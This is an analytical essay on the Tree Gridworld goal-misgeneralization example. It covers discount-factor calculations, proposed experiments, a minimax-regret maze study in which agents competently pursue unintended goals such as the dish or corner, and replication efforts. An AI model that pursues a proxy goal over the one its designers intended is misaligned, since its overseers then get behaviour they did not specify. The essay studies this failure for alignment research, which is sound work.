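The complaint about a "correct" generalization applies only weakly to Tree Gridworld. The designers fixed the reward for every situation, and one can work out from the respawn formula which policies earn the most over the long run. Clearing the forest is a mistake by that measure, whatever the agent's motives. Soares's complaint about merging different failures is more relevant, because a single label could cover both a wrong aim and ignorance of regrowth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the term, for models that draw "incorrect general lessons" from their training data. That description fits an agent that has learned to chop every tree it sees, but it would also fit one that has learned to expect trees to keep growing back.

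One commenter defended the term in a way that critics of the tree example could accept. The commenter suggested that a learner with unlimited data and training time should arrive at the ideal policy for its objective, and that misgeneralization describes the unintended results it may produce before then. In the tree example, goal misgeneralization would then be a kind of incomplete learning.

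## Tests that would separate the two readings

Experiments could narrow the disagreement about the tree agent more than further argument over definitions could. Most would need little compute, since the world is a small grid and Shah's team trained the original agent with a single graphics card.

### Was the reward correct over the agent's horizon?

Both readings assume that the agent would have done better by sparing trees. That is true over the long run, but if the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, felling the last tree is its best choice. In that case, the agent would have nothing more to learn, and the fault would lie in the specification, because designers choose the discount factor along with the reward.

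Shah's team do not calculate how high the discount factor has to be, but the respawn formula is enough for a rough answer. Ignore the time spent walking, and suppose that the agent cuts each new tree as soon as it appears, so that the number of trees stays constant. Cutting one of n trees pays 1 point now. From the next step on, the forest grows at the rate r(n − 1) instead of r(n), and the agent loses the difference at every step. With a discount factor γ, the total loss is

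γ(r(n) − r(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)

The tree is worth keeping if this is more than 1.

| Trees standing | Growth lost per step by cutting one | Worth keeping if γ is above | Value of keeping it at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.920 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.952 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.965 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.981 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 1.3 |

The tenth tree is always worth cutting, because nothing grows while ten are standing. Walking time changes these figures somewhat. At γ = 0.99, a seven-step walk reduces the value of a point by about 7%, which hardly matters for the last tree but could matter for the eighth or ninth.

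Economists have studied this trade-off in fishing and whaling. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark concluded that hunting blue whales to economic extinction could be optimal, because whales reproduce slowly compared with the return on other investments. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied harvests whose benefit is not proportional to their size. They found that extinction is optimal if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only when the initial stock is small. Tree Gridworld is the simpler, proportional case, because each tree earns one point. A discount factor of 0.92 equals an interest rate of about 8.7% per step, which matches the growth the last tree provides.

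In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah's team don't state the discount factor for the tree agent. An appendix says they used the same V-MPO loss as for their CoinRun agent, whose settings came from Song and colleagues' work on Atari games, apart from a few listed changes that don't include the discount factor. Song's team used 0.997 for agents trained on a single Atari game and 0.99 for an agent trained on all 57. The CoinRun network has a 256-unit memory module, and the 57-game agent was the only Atari agent that had one, so 0.99 is more likely. Both values are above every threshold in the table. The tree agent could still have used a different discount factor with the same loss, and Shah remembers some tweaking of hyperparameters.

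The agent's behavior at the end of the run is better evidence of the discount factor. By point D it had stopped chasing trees when six or fewer were standing. It learned this from reward alone, and with a discount factor below 0.92 it would have had no incentive to spare even the last tree. Under the same simplifications, keeping six trees and cutting the seventh is optimal for discount factors between about 0.981 and 0.984. Trained agents are rarely exactly optimal, so this range is a poor estimate of the actual discount factor, but a value below 0.92 is very unlikely.

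A direct test would be to train agents with different discount factors. If the calculation is right, an agent at 0.90 should never stop clearing its grid. One at 0.94 should learn to keep a single tree, one at 0.97 about three, and one at 0.99 close to nine.

The figure of 8.6 points assumes that an agent that spares the last tree will keep sparing it. V-MPO instead evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent then follows its current policy, and a greedy agent that waits one step will cut the tree on the next. Waiting delays the point for the first tree by one step and gives only an 8.7% chance that a second tree appears in the meantime. At γ = 0.99 the expected gain is only about 0.08 points, again ignoring walking. Such a small and infrequent gain may partly explain why restraint took so long to learn even with a correct reward.

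### Why did fast chopping come first?

In the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), two participants at a summer school on AI alignment suspect that agents learn simpler goals by default because a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters. If a network had only three parameters, fixing one would leave a surface of solutions and fixing two would leave only a line, so training would be more likely to find a solution on the surface. In the tree example, the simple rule is to chop regardless of how many trees are left, and the more complex rule is to chop only when more than six are standing.

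The participants describe their ideas as guesses. They treat the 256 copies of the world as a sign that the result is reproducible, although all the copies share one policy. A commenter thought it might be more useful to study the order in which networks learn things, and asked why early training pushes a network towards one habit rather than another.

A simpler explanation is that the agent had hardly seen a sparse forest before its first peak. This overlaps with the first suggestion, about the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because indiscriminate chopping succeeds only while sparse forests are rare.

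The two explanations predict different results if the agent encounters sparse forests from the start. If it mainly lacked experience with them, it should learn restraint at about the same time as it learns to chop well, and the collapse should be much shorter or disappear. If networks learn simple rules first regardless of the evidence, the agent should still chop indiscriminately for a while.

To test this, experimenters could set half of the 256 copies back to between one and three trees every few hundred steps. In that time, a tree that the agent spares can grow into a forest, while a bare grid almost always stays bare, so the agent would repeatedly experience both outcomes. Just starting every grid with one tree would not be enough, because an unskilled agent rarely cuts anything and the forest would fill up in about 50 steps. Wan and colleagues found that resets can themselves help agents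 learn, so a comparison run should reset the same number of copies just as often, but to ten trees.

Nobody has published this experiment, but results from other environments suggest that both experience and built-in biases matter. When Shah's team retrained their CoinRun agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, not just at the very end, the new agent could find coins anywhere in the level. A fairly small change in its experience was enough to correct its goal.

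*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes an experiment on bias. A simulated mouse earns a point for finding cheese in a maze, and in most of the training mazes the cheese lies on a dish. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids that mark the positions of different objects, and the researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish. With a single dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when the cheese and the dish were rarely apart. Extra dish grids made the mouse much more likely to learn to go for the dish. The tree agent's input had only two grids, which leaves little room for such repetition, but its network could have had other biases.

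### Did the agent competently pursue another goal?

A low score alone does not show goal misgeneralization. In the minimax-regret study, the researchers also checked that their agents were skilled where the intended and unintended goals agreed, and that they performed well on the unintended goal where the two conflicted.

The researchers used two kinds of maze besides the one with the dish. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse could learn to head for the corner. In the other, the mouse earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most of the training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that separated the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%, and tested each agent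 on 256 mazes that all separated them.

With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, the agents did badly on the test unless the goals differed in enough of the training mazes, about 10% for the corner and the keys and about 1% for the dish. Below that share, the agents still scored well in mazes where the goals agreed, so they had learned to play the game.

The researchers then scored the same agents on the unintended goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. They had never used this score in training. It was high where the true score was low. They could not find a simple score of this kind for the keys, so they counted how many the mouse was carrying. There were only three chests to open, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had collected too many.

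The paper explains why a few separating mazes may not be enough. If no maze is worth more than one point, an agent that fails in 1% of them loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score can leave such a failure in place.

The study's remedy is to train the agent more often on mazes where it has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the mazes that separate the goals, so it trains on more of them. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method the researchers tried worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. In the key mazes, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. The approach also requires designers to choose the agent's situations, which they can't do in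 a world that never resets.

Longer ordinary training also helped a little. In the dish mazes, with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Further training can therefore correct a failure that clearly counts as goal misgeneralization, so the tree agent's recovery is not a good reason to deny that its failure was one.

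A similar check for the trees would use a frozen copy of the policy from the first peak. With nine or ten trees standing, fast chopping and sustainable chopping require the same behavior, and the copy should harvest about as well as the greedy policy. With one to three trees, where the two conflict, experimenters could measure how quickly the copy fells the trees compared with the greedy policy, and how much reward it collects over the next few thousand steps with normal regrowth.

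Affinity already measures roughly the first of these, but Shah's team published no exact figures. An affinity of 0.9 when there were one to three trees would show that the policy was competently chopping as fast as it could, while 0.3 would greatly weaken the case for attributing that goal to it.

A high figure would not completely resolve the critics' objection, because an agent that wrongly expects trees to keep growing back would also hurry to the last one. Researchers could learn more by running the value function on grids with zero to ten trees and comparing its estimates with the reward the frozen copy then collects. If the estimates for bare grids were much too high, the agent had not yet learned how much reward it loses by clearing a forest. If the estimates were accurate and the policy cut the last tree anyway, ignorance would be a weaker explanation.

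A separate test could show whether a little tuning would have been enough to make the agent chop sustainably. Experimenters could train two networks, one starting with the parameters from the first peak and the other with random parameters, and count the steps until each harvests at, say, 90% of the rate at point D. They would regularly restore the grids to a few trees to avoid the long wait for regrowth that slowed the original run.

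The network from the first peak would almost certainly learn restraint first, because it can already reach trees. Shah's team could reasonably count this as capability, and critics could reply that it only shows skill at reaching trees. A third network could help settle this. It would first learn to chop in a world where felled trees reappear immediately, as they do when the team measures affinity. It would then be good at reaching trees but would never have encountered a forest that runs out. If the network from the first peak learned restraint no faster than this one, there would be little reason to think it had already been capable of more than fast chopping.

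### The state of replication

Shah's team released no code for the experiment, so outside researchers would have to rebuild it before running any of these tests. The closest public substitute is Treechop, which Amy Andrews made for a course on AI alignment and described in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*. Andrews built it on Procgen, a collection of simple video games from OpenAI, and kept the 10 × 10 grid and the idea that trees grow back. Its agent sees drawn images instead of the original's plain grids, and it learns with PPO, a more widely used algorithm than the original's V-MPO. An optional setting makes felled trees leave stumps for a few steps.

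When Andrews wrote about the project in mid-2024, the agent had trained for about 100,000 steps, which took roughly an hour. Andrews had not yet reproduced the collapse and still needed a way to count the trees and calculate affinity. The run was also too short to show much about recovery, since a bare grid has only about a one in ten chance of growing a tree in 100,000 steps. Andrews planned a 30-hour run next, on the type of graphics card that Shah's team had used, for about £45. Nobody appears to have published a later attempt.

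A convincing replication would need many training runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents that learned to find an object in a simplified maze. When the researchers retrained agents and varied only the random seed, the agents' preferences between color and shape could change.

In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah recalled that the gridworld examples had depended a lot on details. In an early version of Monster Gridworld, the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields until the team made the monsters faster. If a rebuilt tree agent never cleared its forest, it might have learned restraint early, or it might be too clumsy to cut trees faster than they grow. Measuring its affinity with ten trees on the grid would distinguish the two, since a clumsy agent would score near 0 even there.
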